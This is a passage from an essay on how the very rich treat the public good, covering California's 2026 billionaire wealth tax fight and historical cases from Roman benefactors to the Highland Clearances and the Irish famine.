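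Brin had also moved to Nevada before the January deadline. Bove (2026), in *Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years*, names five other prominent billionaires who left in time: Brin's co-founder Larry Page, the investor Peter Thiel, the lender Don Hankey, the former Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick and the film director Steven Spielberg. These six were under 3% of California's 214 billionaires but would together have owed $27 billion, according to Munis (2026), in *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*. At a 5% rate, that implies a combined fortune of $540 billion.

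Most of the others stayed, but this is only weak evidence that they were willing to pay. Some had companies or families they didn't want to leave, and some presumably expected the tax to fail. Reports conflict on whether Mark Zuckerberg left. Bove wrote in May that Zuckerberg had moved away after the deadline, but KSL's *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* reports that he said he would stay for eight years and had arranged for his company, Meta, to help him pay without losing his ownership stake.

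Self-interest alone could justify spending on this scale. Analysts cited by IBTimes UK thought Brin could owe close to $14 billion if he still counted as a resident on 1 January. Had he been certain to count, spending $102 million would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of the tax passing by one percentage point. His move made him less likely to count. If there was a one in ten chance that he still did, his expected bill if the tax passed was $1.4 billion, and the campaign needed to cut the chance of it passing by about seven percentage points to be worth the money. That was still a reasonable bet for a campaign that outspent its opponents by more than ten to one.

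### Proposition 42 and the next tax

Building a Better California also paid for two rival measures. Proposition 41 would have required audits of new special taxes and limited how the state could use them. Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on personal assets. Either could have cancelled Proposition 40 if it passed with more votes than Proposition 40 received, as the Los Angeles Times' *Google co-founder Sergey Brin spending more than $100 million* (2026) explained before the election.

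Proposition 41 failed, but voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans retroactive taxes and taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. State lawmakers can't override it, so only another public vote can undo it, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Wallace (2026) points out in *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax* that California had never taxed most of this wealth, but its lawmakers could have done so until Proposition 42 passed.

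Proposition 42 may be better evidence than Proposition 40 of what owners would do without constraints. Defeating Proposition 40 saved a few hundred people a single payment, while Proposition 42 made it harder for voters to pass a similar tax later and will protect fortunes that don't exist yet, including any that AI creates. But we can't be sure the donors cared about those later fortunes, because they also needed Proposition 42 as a way to cancel Proposition 40's tax. The campaign presented Proposition 42 to voters as protection for ordinary savings, although Proposition 40 would have taxed only those retirement accounts that belonged to billionaires and held more than $10 million.

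### Why the spending totals differ

News reports put the cost of the opposition campaign at from $317 million to more than $500 million. The lowest figure is an earlier count by the news site CalMatters, reported in Common Dreams' *California Billionaire Tax Headed for Defeat After $300+ Million Ad Blitz*. Higher figures appear in El Financiero's *Victoria para multimillonarios en California* (2026), in EconoTimes' *California Voters Reject Billionaire Tax After Tech-Backed Opposition* (2026), which cites the Guardian, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026).

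| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $316.7 million | Spending against Proposition 40, including support for 41 and 42, early count | Common Dreams |
| Over $333 million | Money raised by Building a Better California | WFTV |
| $378.4 million | Wealthy opponents' donations against Proposition 40 | Jefferson Public Radio |
| Over $395 million | Money spent by Building a Better California up to election day | El Financiero |
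| Nearly $425 million | Money raised by the whole opposition effort | EconoTimes |
| Over $500 million | Money against 40 and for 41 and 42, in filings up to 17 November | Los Angeles Times |

Most of these figures are compatible. Some cover one committee and others the whole campaign, and the largest comes from the latest filings. The $333 million is probably out of date, since a committee that had raised only that much could hardly have spent $395 million. McCarthy and Katzenberger report in *Sergey Brin’s big victory in California* that the committee's totals include $17 million for housing and environmental measures. Some counts may include the same money twice if one committee passed it to another. Common Dreams reported that opponents outspent supporters 250 to 1, but that would have required more than $8 billion.

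Brin's total is less certain. State records showed $102 million in August, and McCarthy and Katzenberger wrote just after the election that he had given nothing since mid-July. But El Financiero and the Los Angeles Times both put his contribution at more than $130 million. He may have given to other committees or made a late gift. Even $130 million is less than 0.06% of his fortune, which El Financiero puts at $233 billion.

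### How much the tax would have raised

The dispute over revenue matters because a billionaire who expected the tax to lose money could oppose it out of concern for the people it was meant to help. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) estimated about the same, or 5% of the roughly $2 trillion the state's billionaires own. The Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank at Stanford University, estimated about $40 billion, and CBS News reported a later Stanford estimate of $30 billion.

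Much of the gap comes from billionaires leaving the state. CBS News reports that those who left took about 30% of the state's billionaire wealth with them. If the total was $1.8 trillion before they left, their departure cuts the possible revenue from $90 billion to $63 billion. The Hoover researchers then deducted more for lawsuits.

Neither side was neutral. Emmanuel Saez gave the measure's drafters unpaid advice on its design, as Boll and colleagues disclose. The nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office said only that the tax would probably raise "tens of billions of dollars", because nobody knew what billionaires would do to reduce their tax bills or how share prices would change.

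The two sides disagree even more about the years after the tax. Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, an essay on the Hoover study, argues that billionaires would treat a one-time tax as a sign of more to come, so more of them would leave and the state would permanently lose their income tax. The Hoover researchers therefore expected the state to end up poorer in most scenarios. But the Legislative Analyst's Office expected income tax losses of less than $1 billion a year. At that rate, ignoring interest, it would take more than 30 years for the losses to cancel out even $30 billion in revenue from the tax.

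### Opponents who had nothing to pay

Many opponents were not billionaires. They included Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Medical Association, Planned Parenthood's California affiliates and Katie Porter, a former congresswoman. Newsom and Porter had supported other taxes on the rich, but thought this one would drive wealthy people away and reduce the state's income.

The California Teachers Association also opposed Proposition 40, but it put nearly $70 million into campaigns on the same ballot, including one for Proposition 3, which made a temporary income tax on high earners permanent. The union had a practical reason to prefer Proposition 3, which mostly funds schools, because Proposition 40 was exempt from the rule that gives schools a share of state money. The California Budget & Policy Center had also warned that Proposition 40's money was temporary and wouldn't support other vital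 services. People could therefore want the rich to pay more and still think Proposition 40 was a bad way to do it.

Prominent supporters included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, both Nobel Prize winners. The best-known exception among billionaires was Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia. The tax would have cost him more than $8 billion, according to Fortune (2026). He said he was "perfectly fine" with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says He’s ‘Perfectly Fine’ With Billionaires Tax* (2026), and later called paying taxes a "way of giving back". CP24's *The billionaires telling other billionaires to shut up and pay their taxes* (2026) groups him with Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager.

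Huang's "perfectly fine" remark expressed acceptance of the tax rather than support, although CBS News called him a supporter. He made it on 6 January, when it was already too late to avoid the tax by moving. His decision to stay past the deadline while the founders of Google left is better evidence of his attitude, because it could have cost him billions.

### What would separate the motives

The billionaires' opposition could come from self-interest, distrust of the state or a sincere belief that the tax would do harm, and many donors probably had more than one of these motives. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, complained that founders would have to sell large parts of their companies to pay for "fraud, waste, and political favors". He could believe this and still object mainly because he wanted to keep his shares.

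Frank Slootman, chairman of the software company Snowflake, gave $5 million to the opposition. He lives in Montana and presumably would have owed nothing, so avoiding the tax himself doesn't explain his gift. According to El Financiero, he called the issue existential because it could disrupt "our" way of life and force people to move. He seems to have been thinking about people like himself rather than about patients.

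Someone who distrusted the state with money should also have opposed Proposition 3, but the unions backing that tax had expected little opposition. Self-interest easily explains the contrast, since billionaires' California income tax came to only about 0.2% of their wealth in 2025. Sincere concern about harm could also explain it, because extending a tax that high earners had been paying since 2012 was less risky.

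The clearest test would be whether the tax's opponents gave as much to healthcare for poor Californians as they would have owed in tax. A donor who didn't trust the state could pay clinics directly. Matching the campaign's $378 million would not be enough, since that would replace less than 0.4% of the $100 billion in federal funding that the union said California would lose. Luckey, whose fortune was $3.6 billion, would need to give about $180 million, and for Brin the figure could be $14 billion. A fair test would allow a few years for such gifts.

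A federal tax would provide a second test of whether opponents of Proposition 40 sincerely expected billionaires to leave California. Nobody can escape a federal tax by moving to Nevada, so someone who opposed the proposition only for that reason should find a federal version much easier to accept. Newsom said he would prefer to tax billionaires federally. If the donors who agreed with him about California also paid for a campaign for a federal tax on themselves, their prediction would look sincere.

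### Quiet politics

Donors to Building a Better California avoided attention. About 80 people gave it more than $333 million, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won*. Organisers knew that voters had little sympathy for the very rich, so the advertising featured emergency workers, employees and local organisations. In the last six weeks, donors gave more than two-thirds of the money as shares, which spared them the capital gains tax due if they had sold the shares first.

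For *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), the political scientists Benjamin Page, Jason Seawright and Matthew Lacombe used automated web searches to collect everything the 100 richest Americans had said or done in public about taxes and social programmes over about ten years. Most had said little or nothing about tax policy, and 97 had said nothing about Social Security. Yet many of those who stayed quiet gave large sums to politicians and groups that wanted to cut taxes on the wealthy, abolish the estate tax or shrink Social Security.

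Political donations, unlike survey answers, cost money, and most of these billionaires donated in ways that favoured lower taxes. Because most of them are silent about taxes, public statements give a biased impression of their views. Warren Buffett and Bill Gates often talk about taxes and have called for the rich to pay more, so anyone who judges billionaires by their interviews hears mostly from an unusual minority.

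However, donations are an imperfect guide to views on tax. A donor to a Republican senator may care mainly about abortion, defence or the regulation of her own industry. A billionaire who privately favours higher taxes might also keep quiet to avoid annoying her friends. But if most of the silent billionaires favoured higher taxes, it would be odd for so much of their money to go to politicians who oppose them.

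### What the rich did when nobody could check

Tax evasion is illegal and hidden, unlike lobbying or moving, so it comes closer to showing how the very rich would act without constraints. For decades, a rich European could put money in a Swiss bank and be fairly confident that the tax authorities at home would never find out.

In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman measured how many people hid wealth offshore to evade tax. They took names from leaked customer records of HSBC's Swiss bank and of Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose files became the Panama Papers. They matched these names to tax and wealth records for the whole populations of Norway, Sweden and Denmark, and added people who had confessed to hidden wealth under tax amnesties. The combined data showed how hidden wealth was spread between richer and poorer households.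 They then applied that pattern to an estimate of all the wealth Scandinavians held offshore, and calculated the unpaid tax.

The richest 0.01% of households, those with fortunes of at least about $45 million, evaded around 25% of the taxes they owed. Random audits found evasion of less than 5% at every level of wealth, but auditors mostly miss money in foreign banks. The 25% estimate uses leaked records from one bank and one law firm, and it assumes that their customers resemble other people with money offshore. It is an average, so it doesn't mean that every household in the group cheated, and most of them never appeared in the leaks.

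Opportunity probably explains much of the gap. In a 2011 study of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found almost no evasion of income that employers and banks report to the tax authority, but substantial evasion of income that people report themselves. People who live on salaries might evade as much tax as the very rich if they could hide their income.

The Scandinavian result is quite good evidence about what the rich do when nobody can check, though it is poor evidence that they are less honest than other people. The three countries are among the world's most trusted and least corrupt, and their taxes pay for services that almost everyone uses. Even there, some of the richest paid less tax than they owed once secrecy made it safe. When Norway later made secrecy riskier, many of them came forward. In another study, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman found that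 the tax payments of those who came forward rose by about 30% and stayed higher.

### Paying extra by choice

A few governments have invited people to pay more tax than they owe. Massachusetts cut its income tax after a vote in 2000 but kept a higher rate of 5.85% for anyone who chose to pay it. The ordinary rate is now 5%, so the higher rate adds $850 to the tax on $100,000 of taxable income. In a typical year, about one taxpayer in several thousand has chosen the higher rate, raising a few hundred thousand dollars at most.

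In June 2017, Norway's conservative government opened a scheme that let people voluntarily pay more tax than they owed, in response to opponents who said taxes were too low. Soon afterwards, the press reported total receipts of about $1,300.

Such figures are weak evidence that people who call for higher taxes are hypocrites, though critics of higher taxes often cite them as proof. The formula at the start of this section shows why. A Norwegian who paid an extra $10,000 would not have noticed any change in the hospitals. Under a general tax, she would pay the same $10,000, but millions of others would pay too. She could therefore consistently refuse to pay extra voluntarily and still vote for the tax. Some Norwegians may also have stayed away because they saw the scheme as a political stunt. The figures do show that very few people get much warm glow from paying tax, so a government without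 the power to compel payment could not rely on that feeling.

Some rich people ask governments to make them pay more tax. In a 2011 article for the New York Times, Buffett wrote that he had paid 17.4% of his taxable income in federal tax, while the other people in his office had paid an average of 36%, and he asked Congress to raise taxes on people like him. Patriotic Millionaires, whose poll of the wealthy appeared earlier, also campaigns for higher taxes on the rich. Its members are a small, self-selected group, and campaigning costs them little unless the tax passes. If it did pass, they would have to pay it every year, even if they no longer wanted to.

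The Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn had campaigned for taxes on inherited wealth, which Austria doesn't levy. In 2024 she gave €25 million, most of what she had inherited from her grandmother, to a council of 50 Austrian residents chosen to reflect the population. The council decided to divide the money among 77 organisations. Legally this was a gift, but unlike most donors, she gave up the choice of where the money went, as a taxpayer does.

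## Noblesse oblige: what past elites gave and why

For most of history, the rich paid very little tax towards the welfare of the poor. As late as 1930, no country spent even 5% of its national income on public social programmes (Lindert 2013, *Private Welfare and the Welfare State*). Poor people whose families couldn't help them depended heavily on what richer people chose to give. Many elites said that their high rank obliged them to provide for those below them, a belief known by the French phrase noblesse oblige.

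We can test whether past elites took their professed duties seriously by choosing one such duty, estimating what share of their income they paid to meet it, and asking what kept them paying. Income is usually a better measure than wealth because old records list rents more reliably than the value of estates. What kept them paying is the hardest part to establish. A Roman landowner who paid for a bathhouse may have cared about the bathers, but he also wanted them to cheer him in public.

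### Public giving in Greek and Roman cities

Rich families in Greek and Roman cities paid for temples, baths, festivals and handouts of oil, grain or money, and the cities thanked them with statues and inscriptions. Historians call this euergetism, from the Greek word for benefactor. In *Bread and Circuses* (1976), the French historian Paul Veyne argued that benefactors gave because generosity displayed their superiority and because their fellow citizens expected it. He rejected the idea that they were bribing a dangerous crowd or running an early welfare state.

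A typical city in Asia Minor, now part of Turkey, could have paid for its normal services without any benefactors, according to Zuiderhoek's *Citizens, elites and benefactors* (2006). Many textbooks instead explain the gifts by saying that imperial taxes left cities too poor to pay for their own amenities. Zuiderhoek estimates that the elite of a typical city gave no more than a few percent of its income in a year, even when he bases the figure on some of the most expensive gifts on record. Most gifts towards public buildings covered only repairs, decoration or a few columns.

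A few percent of income is close to what the 400 richest Americans gave as a share of their latest yearly gain in wealth. The Roman elites' gifts, much of which went on marble, were a small part of the empire's economy. Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen, in *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income* (2009), estimated that these elites received about a fifth of all income. If they gave away 3% of that, their gifts came to 0.6% of the empire's total income.

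Zuiderhoek disagrees with Veyne about the purpose of the gifts. He argues that they helped the rich keep power as their share of it grew. He uses the political scientist David Beetham's test, under which power is legitimate if it follows rules, rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules, and the ruled openly consent. Roman laws supplied the rules, including a minimum fortune of 100,000 sesterces for town councillors. Inscriptions praised benefactors for the virtues that supposedly entitled them to lead, and citizens showed their consent by cheering them in public.

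Aristotle had given oligarchs similar advice centuries earlier. In a passage quoted in Maehle's *Munificence in Democratic and Oligarchic Political Systems*, he advises them to mark their entry into office with splendid sacrifices and public building, so that the people will enjoy the feasts, admire the city and be glad to see the regime last.

The timing of the gifts supports Zuiderhoek's explanation. In his sample of more than 500 gifts, giving peaked around the middle of the second century, when the gap between rich and poor citizens had become unusually wide. It declined from about 220, as the imperial government took more control and keeping the peace locally mattered less to city elites. If they had been giving out of a settled sense of duty, they should have continued despite that change. But the third century also brought war and other crises, so some families may have had less to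 give.

Benefactors gave mainly to citizens of their own city, whose consent they wanted, and in unequal amounts. In one distribution at Sillyon, a woman named Menodora gave each councillor more than 80 denarii, each ordinary citizen fewer than 10, and freed slaves fewer still. Much of the money came from the work of tenants and slaves on the elite's land outside the city. They received little of it, and the elite used force on many of them. Zuiderhoek thinks the rich were easier to admire because townspeople met them as customers and benefactors rather than as landlords.

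We know about these gifts mostly from inscriptions honouring the donors, who often paid for the stone or statue themselves. The inscriptions don't record the years in which someone gave nothing, and tenants left almost no account of their landlords. Many stones have also disappeared, so any estimate of how often people gave is partly guesswork.

### Monastic alms before the dissolution

Monks had a more explicit duty to the poor than Roman councillors did. According to Ancient Origins' *The Plight of the Poor*, Archbishop Lanfranc's constitutions of 1077, which followed the sixth-century Rule of St Benedict, required English monasteries to provide for the poor, disabled and destitute nearby.

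Historians have long argued about how well the monasteries provided for the poor. Cope's *Monastic Charity and Poor Relief in Early Tudor England* describes the old Catholic view that Henry VIII created the need for public poor relief by closing the monasteries, and a later reaction against that view by scholars such as Alexander Savine. In 1909, Savine used the Valor Ecclesiasticus, the king's 1535 survey of Church income, to estimate alms at under 3% of monastic income. Neil Rushton returned to the survey in *Monastic charitable provision in Tudor England* (2001) and concluded that religious houses and hospitals had given more, and more carefully, than earlier historians thought. His work points to about 7%. On a total monastic income of roughly £160,000 a year, the two estimates come to about £5,000 and £11,000.

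The estimates differ mainly because of what the survey left out. The king's commissioners were assessing a tax, and they generally let a monastery deduct alms only if a founder had made them a legal obligation. They ignored most leftover food handed out at the gate, casual gifts to beggars and hospitality to travellers. Savine stayed close to the recorded sums, while Rushton counted more kinds of help and allowed for alms that the commissioners had refused or failed to list. Suppose an abbey with an income of £500 owed £14 in alms under a founder's will and gave away another £21 in food. The survey would show alms of 2.8% of income, although the abbey had given 7%.

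The survey recorded the alms that monks had to give but missed most of those they gave freely, which makes their motives harder to judge. It also didn't record how many people went hungry because they lived too far from a rich monastery to walk there.

*God and Mammon* (Peyton, 2025) describes the dissolution of the monasteries as the largest single transfer of wealth in England between the Norman Conquest and today. Parliament tried to transfer part of the duty along with the land. A 1536 act required the new owners of smaller monasteries to keep up a household on the site, with a monthly fine if they didn't. Officials rarely enforced the clause, many owners ignored it, and Parliament repealed it in 1624.

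### English charity and the compulsory poor rate

The parishes eventually took over the care of the poor and paid for it with a tax on property, the poor rate. By 1696 they were spending about £400,000 a year, or just under 1% of national income, according to the economic historian George Boyer. Most of it went to old people, orphans and widows with young children. By about 1800, spending had passed £4 million, as Waddell (2014) notes, though prices and the population had risen too.

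Lindert compared this tax with what charities gave, and added figures for other countries.

| Source of help | Place and date | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Poor rate | England and Wales, just before 1834 | About 2.5% |
| Charities | England and Wales, 1819–37 | At most 0.40% |
| Charities | England and Wales, 1861–76 | At most 0.10% |
| Churches and private donors | Netherlands, 1790 | 0.67% to 1.49% |
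| Churches | France, 1790 | At most 0.17% |
| All philanthropy | United States, 1927 | 1.52% |
| Philanthropy for youth services, welfare and race relations | United States, 1927 | 0.10% |

In the early nineteenth century, the poor rate raised at least six times as much as English charities gave. The gap in help for the poor was probably wider, since many charities supported worship, apprenticeships or general hospitals. The Dutch figure shows that voluntary giving could exceed the English level, but even the top of the Dutch range is well below the peak of the English poor rate.

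Lindert acknowledges that his figures miss unrecorded gifts, and his Victorian figure looks much too low as a measure of all charity. Sampson Low's 1861 directory listed 640 London charities with a combined income of about £2.4 million. These London charities alone received roughly 0.3% of British national income, although they included Bible and missionary societies. Still, even three or four times Lindert's maximum would have been far less than the poor rate raised before 1834.

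Parliament cut poor relief sharply in 1834. If the rich had cared mainly about whether the poor had enough to eat, we would expect charity to have made up much of the difference, but there is no sign of this in Lindert's figures. Nina Boberg-Fazlic and Paul Sharp studied the decades around 1800 and found that charities had higher incomes where poor relief was rising, according to the Economic History Society's *Welfare Spending Doesn't 'Crowd Out' Charitable Work* (2017). Donors who cared only about the recipients would have given less as relief rose. However, local hardship could have increased both relief and donations.

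American incomes grew enormously between 1800 and 1927, and there was no welfare state to discourage giving, yet private giving remained small. Lindert suggests that donors got a warm glow from giving even a little, and felt no need to give until it hurt. This would explain why every country had thousands of charities and widespread poverty at the same time.

Parishes owed relief only to people with a legal settlement there and could send others away. Charities could be more selective. From 1869, the Charity Organisation Society investigated applicants to separate the "deserving" poor from people it blamed for their own poverty.

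Magistrates could seize the goods of anyone who refused to pay the poor rate, and many ratepayers were farmers of modest means, so the rate does not measure how generous the rich were. But landowners controlled Parliament and kept the system going for more than two centuries. One reason was that the farmers who ran rural parishes needed labourers at harvest, and winter relief stopped those labourers from moving away.

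### Carnegie and Rockefeller

In his 1889 essay "Wealth", the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie wrote that a rich man should live modestly, treat the rest of his fortune as a trust for the community, and spend it during his lifetime. Carnegie gave away about $350 million, or around 90% of his fortune, and paid for more than 2,500 libraries. John D. Rockefeller, who made his money in oil, gave away about $540 million and passed nearly $500 million to his family, so he gave away roughly half of the combined total.

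Both shares are far above the 4.4% that today's Forbes 400 have given. Carnegie made most of his gifts before the United States introduced a deduction for charitable giving in 1917, so tax relief can't explain them. But neither man was typical. William Henry Vanderbilt, the richest American of his day, left almost all of his roughly $200 million to his family when he died in 1885.

Carnegie was much less generous to his workers. In 1886 he published an essay defending their right to form unions. But in 1892, when the union contract at his steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania, was about to expire, he backed a plan by his manager, Henry Clay Frick, to run the works without the union. Frick locked the workers out and sent for 300 armed guards from the Pinkerton detective agency. At least ten people died in the battle that followed. The state militia then took control of the town, the union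 collapsed, and many of the men went back to longer shifts at lower pay.

Carnegie had already given a reason in "Wealth" for preferring libraries to higher wages. He argued that a great sum spent on public purposes did the masses more good than the same sum distributed among them in small amounts over many years. He also thought most almsgiving encouraged drunkenness and idleness. So he was willing to give the money away, but he wanted to decide how it was spent. Steelworkers who worked twelve hours a day had little time to use a library. In 1901 Carnegie set up a $4 million fund for injured and retired employees, a little over 1% of his lifetime giving.

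The Rockefellers' record is similar. In April 1914, National Guardsmen and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, and about 20 people died, 11 of them children. Weeks earlier, John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family was the mining company's largest shareholder, had told Congress that he would support the company's managers against the union on principle, whatever it cost him. He may well have been sincere, but people can give up money for a principle without helping those who depend on them.

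Guilt over the deaths at Homestead and Ludlow can't have started the giving, because Carnegie published "Wealth" three years before Homestead and Rockefeller set up his foundation a year before Ludlow. A wish to be admired is harder to rule out, since both men were famous and widely hated, and many of the libraries have Carnegie's name over the door. Carnegie's gifts are easy to trace through buildings and foundation archives, but nobody kept comparable accounts of what his workers' families lost in wages after 1892.

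### When elites accept collective care for the poor

Abram de Swaan thought fear of the poor helped to bring about public welfare in Europe, but fear is only one part of his theory of when elites agree to provide for the poor together. *Elite Perceptions of the Poor* (de Swaan, Manor and colleagues, 2000) sets out three conditions. Elites must see that the poor affect them, as a threat or as a resource (workers, soldiers or voters). They must feel some responsibility for how the poor live. And they must believe that a workable remedy exists. Even then, each may hold back for fear that others won't pay, so they also need a way to share the burden.

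| Case | Threat or resource? | Sense of responsibility | Faith in a remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek and Roman cities | Citizens could riot or withhold consent | Towards fellow citizens | For civic comforts, not for poverty | Individual gifts |
| English monasteries | Little threat, but donors valued poor people's prayers | Strong, by religious rule | For hunger today, not for poverty | Alms from each house |
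| The poor rate | Riots, and labour at harvest | Towards the parish's own poor | Strong at first, weak by 1834 | A compulsory tax |
| Carnegie and Rockefeller | Strikes, and labour in mills and mines | As trustees of their wealth | For education and medicine, not alms or higher wages | Individual gifts |

The theory fits the poor rate best, the only one of these arrangements that was collective. It also helps explain why Parliament cut relief in 1834, less than four years after farm labourers rioted across southern England. The threat was still recent, but reformers had come to believe that relief made people idle, so they no longer thought the existing remedy worked.

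The monasteries are a partial exception, because monks gave even though they had little to fear from the poor. But they gave only a few percent of their income, and each monastery acted alone. This suggests that a sense of responsibility can produce some giving without that fear, but perhaps not much.

Schooling is a bigger problem for the theory. Lindert estimates that from about 1717 to 1891, the English government could have recovered the cost of tax-funded primary schools from the pupils' later taxes. The rich had good reason to see poor children as a resource, but for most of that time they refused to pay for their schooling. Lindert thinks policy changed because the vote spread to people who would benefit.

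The English case is also a weak test because de Swaan based his theory on the history of welfare in Europe and the United States. And historians often have to infer what elites believed from what they did, which makes it easy to attribute beliefs that fit the theory. Brazil provides a fairer test. Reis's *Poverty in the Eyes of Brazilian Elites* found, through surveys and interviews, that elites saw poverty as a problem for themselves and believed in remedies, but didn't think it was their responsibility to act.

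The theory predicts that elites will do less for the poor the less the poor affect them, which is worrying in the case of AI owners. But sharing the burden could be easier for them. Lindert points out that when a few people hold most of the money available for charity, each knows that her contribution matters, so she has less reason to wait for others to give.

### Evidence that some of them meant it

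Gifts that were secret, very costly or against the donor's class interest are the best evidence that donors sincerely felt a duty to give. Secret gifts are the least likely to leave a trace, so historians usually find them only when private papers survive. The banker Henry Thornton, an evangelical member of Parliament, gave away about six-sevenths of his income before he married in 1796 and around a third of it in later years. Rockefeller's first account book shows he gave away about 6% of his wages as a teenage clerk in 1855, when he had no public reputation to protect.

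Carnegie supported heavy taxes on large estates, against the interests of his class, though this cost him little because he planned to give his fortune away before he died. Robert Carter III, a Virginia planter, gave up much more. In 1791 he began freeing more than 450 people he held as slaves, which cost him a large part of his fortune and angered his neighbours, who feared that their own slaves would expect the same. No law required this, and his main reason seems to have been religious conviction.

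Virginia had let any owner free slaves since 1782, and many planters said slavery was wrong. In 1800 the state still had nearly 350,000 slaves and only about 20,000 free Black people.

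## Historical cases in which owners no longer needed people or could not be checked

Most of the elites described so far still needed the people they gave to, as labourers, voters or admirers. A few elites stopped needing them, or gained powers that nobody could check, but still said they had the same duties. These cases come closest to the question about AI, because we can compare how the same sort of people behaved before and after a constraint changed.

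The five cases here come from Scotland, Ireland, the Congo, Virginia and the Persian Gulf. None is a clean experiment, because in each case something else changed at about the same time, usually prices, population or the owners' income.

### Highland chiefs and their clansmen

The chief of a Scottish Highland clan owed his clansmen secure possession of their land, and they owed him rent, loyalty and military service. T. M. Devine describes this bargain in *The Scottish Clearances* (2018), according to the London Review of Books. Chiefs had less use for private armies after 1746, when the British government crushed the last Jacobite rebellion. But they soon found other uses for a large population. They supplied recruits to the British army for money and had tenants gather and burn kelp, a seaweed whose ash was used to make chemicals.

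While this lasted, landlords tried to stop people from leaving. The government briefly banned emigration in 1775. The Passenger Vessels Act of 1803 supposedly improved conditions on emigrant ships, but its real purpose was to raise fares so that fewer people could afford to go. In 1794, Alexander Macdonell of Glengarry threatened to evict any small tenant who refused to enlist in his regiments. Needing people gave landlords a reason to keep them on the land, but not necessarily to treat them well.

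Meanwhile, sheep were becoming more profitable than tenants. A flock of 10,000 needed only 16 shepherds. *Debating the Highland Clearances* (Richards, 2007) reports that the county of Argyll had almost no sheep in 1760, 278,000 in 1800 and 827,000 in 1855. By about 1840, large sheep farms covered 85% of Sutherland. Peace in 1815 ended most of the demand for soldiers, and the prices of kelp and cattle collapsed.

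The landlords' conduct changed as their need for people fell. Until about 1810, almost all landlords who cleared the inland glens expected to keep their tenants by moving them to the coast to work as fishermen, kelp workers or crofters, who rented plots too small to live on. The Sutherland estate planned to move most of 15,000 people this way. It spent heavily on new coastal settlements, though many families arrived before their houses were finished. After 1820, more and more landlords wanted people to leave their estates altogether. The owner of the island of Arran had always opposed emigration, but in 1828 and 1829 he cleared 1,500 people, a fifth of the population, and encouraged them to emigrate. Between 1841 and 1861, the crofting districts lost about 30% of their people.

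Some landlords tried to keep or support their tenants, and it usually cost them a lot. John Mackenzie of Gairloch studied small farms in Belgium and tried to introduce their methods so that his crofters could stay. His biographer thinks the family could have at least doubled its income by replacing hundreds of crofters with three or four sheep farmers. Instead, the estate nearly went bankrupt. Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan, on Skye, fed thousands of people when the potato crop failed in the 1840s. The expense ruined him, and he had to take a salaried job in London. David Stewart of Garth urged his fellow landowners in 1819 to keep their tenants, but five years later, with his debts growing, he was urging his own tenants to emigrate. A Guardian review of Devine's book, quoted in Socialist Courier's *A History of the Dispossessed* (2018), puts the landlords who tried to keep people "in a small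 minority".

More landlords behaved well during the potato famine that began in 1846. Richards thinks that those who still held their land generally did their best to relieve hunger. But government officials also put pressure on them by inspecting the estates of landlords who could afford relief but weren't providing it, and threatening to sell their land to recover the cost. James Matheson, who had made his fortune in the opium trade, spent £33,000 in three years to support his tenants on Lewis. He then made more than 2,300 of them choose between starving at home and sailing to Canada.

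Population growth is the main rival explanation for the clearances. The population of the Western Isles rose by 80% between 1755 and 1821, on some of the worst soil in Britain. Richards points out that people left in large numbers whatever their landlord did, and suspects that small farms could never have supported them all. This makes greed a less convincing explanation for the later clearances. But landlords had encouraged this growth while it was profitable, and most did not accept lasting responsibility for the result.

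Ownership of the Highlands also changed. Many chiefs had fallen into debt by trying to live like gentlemen in London and Edinburgh, and by the middle of the nineteenth century, outsiders had bought more than two-thirds of Highland estates. These buyers had inherited no duty to the tenants. So a chief who kept his tenants and lost money on them might only delay the clearance until his creditors sold the land.

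### Irish landlords in the famine

Irish landlords had no clan bargain with their tenants. Most were Protestants with Catholic tenants, and some lived in England. Still, officials and clergy often told them they owed something to the people on their land. In 1838 Thomas Drummond, a senior official in Dublin, reminded the magistrates of Tipperary that property "has its duties as well as its rights". Landlords also had a practical reason to put up with poor tenants, who paid rent and worked for very little.

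That reason disappeared when blight destroyed a third of the potato crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. About one million people died, one in eight of the population, according to Ó Gráda's *Ireland's Great Famine*. Tenants without food couldn't pay rent, and the smallest holdings now cost their owners money. Landlords had to pay the local tax for poor relief on any holding worth less than £4 a year, according to the history website page *Effects of the Famine 1*.

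Ó Gráda describes a massive response from private donors, especially through the Catholic Church and the Quakers, until compassion fatigue set in. In early 1847, church collections for an appeal in Queen Victoria's name raised about £170,000. Collections for a second appeal that October raised about £30,000, although the famine went on for several more years. Giving also fell because the 1847 crop had escaped the blight, the government was treating the crisis as a local problem, and London was in a banking panic. But donors did not return on the same scale when blight ruined most of the 1848 harvest.

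Even at its height, private relief could not replace state relief. Publicly funded soup kitchens fed three million people a day at their peak in 1847, and deaths seem to have fallen while they were open. The government then closed them and left the poor to rely on workhouses, which local taxpayers had to fund.

The relief law of 1847 contained a clause proposed by William Gregory, a member of Parliament whose family owned land in Galway. *Colm Tóibín on the Great Irish Famine* explains that a family with more than a quarter of an acre could get no relief until it gave up its land. Landlords who wanted to replace tenants with cattle no longer had to force out every tenant, because hunger could make them leave. The historian Peter Gray, whom Tóibín quotes, calls the clause "a charter for land clearance and consolidation".

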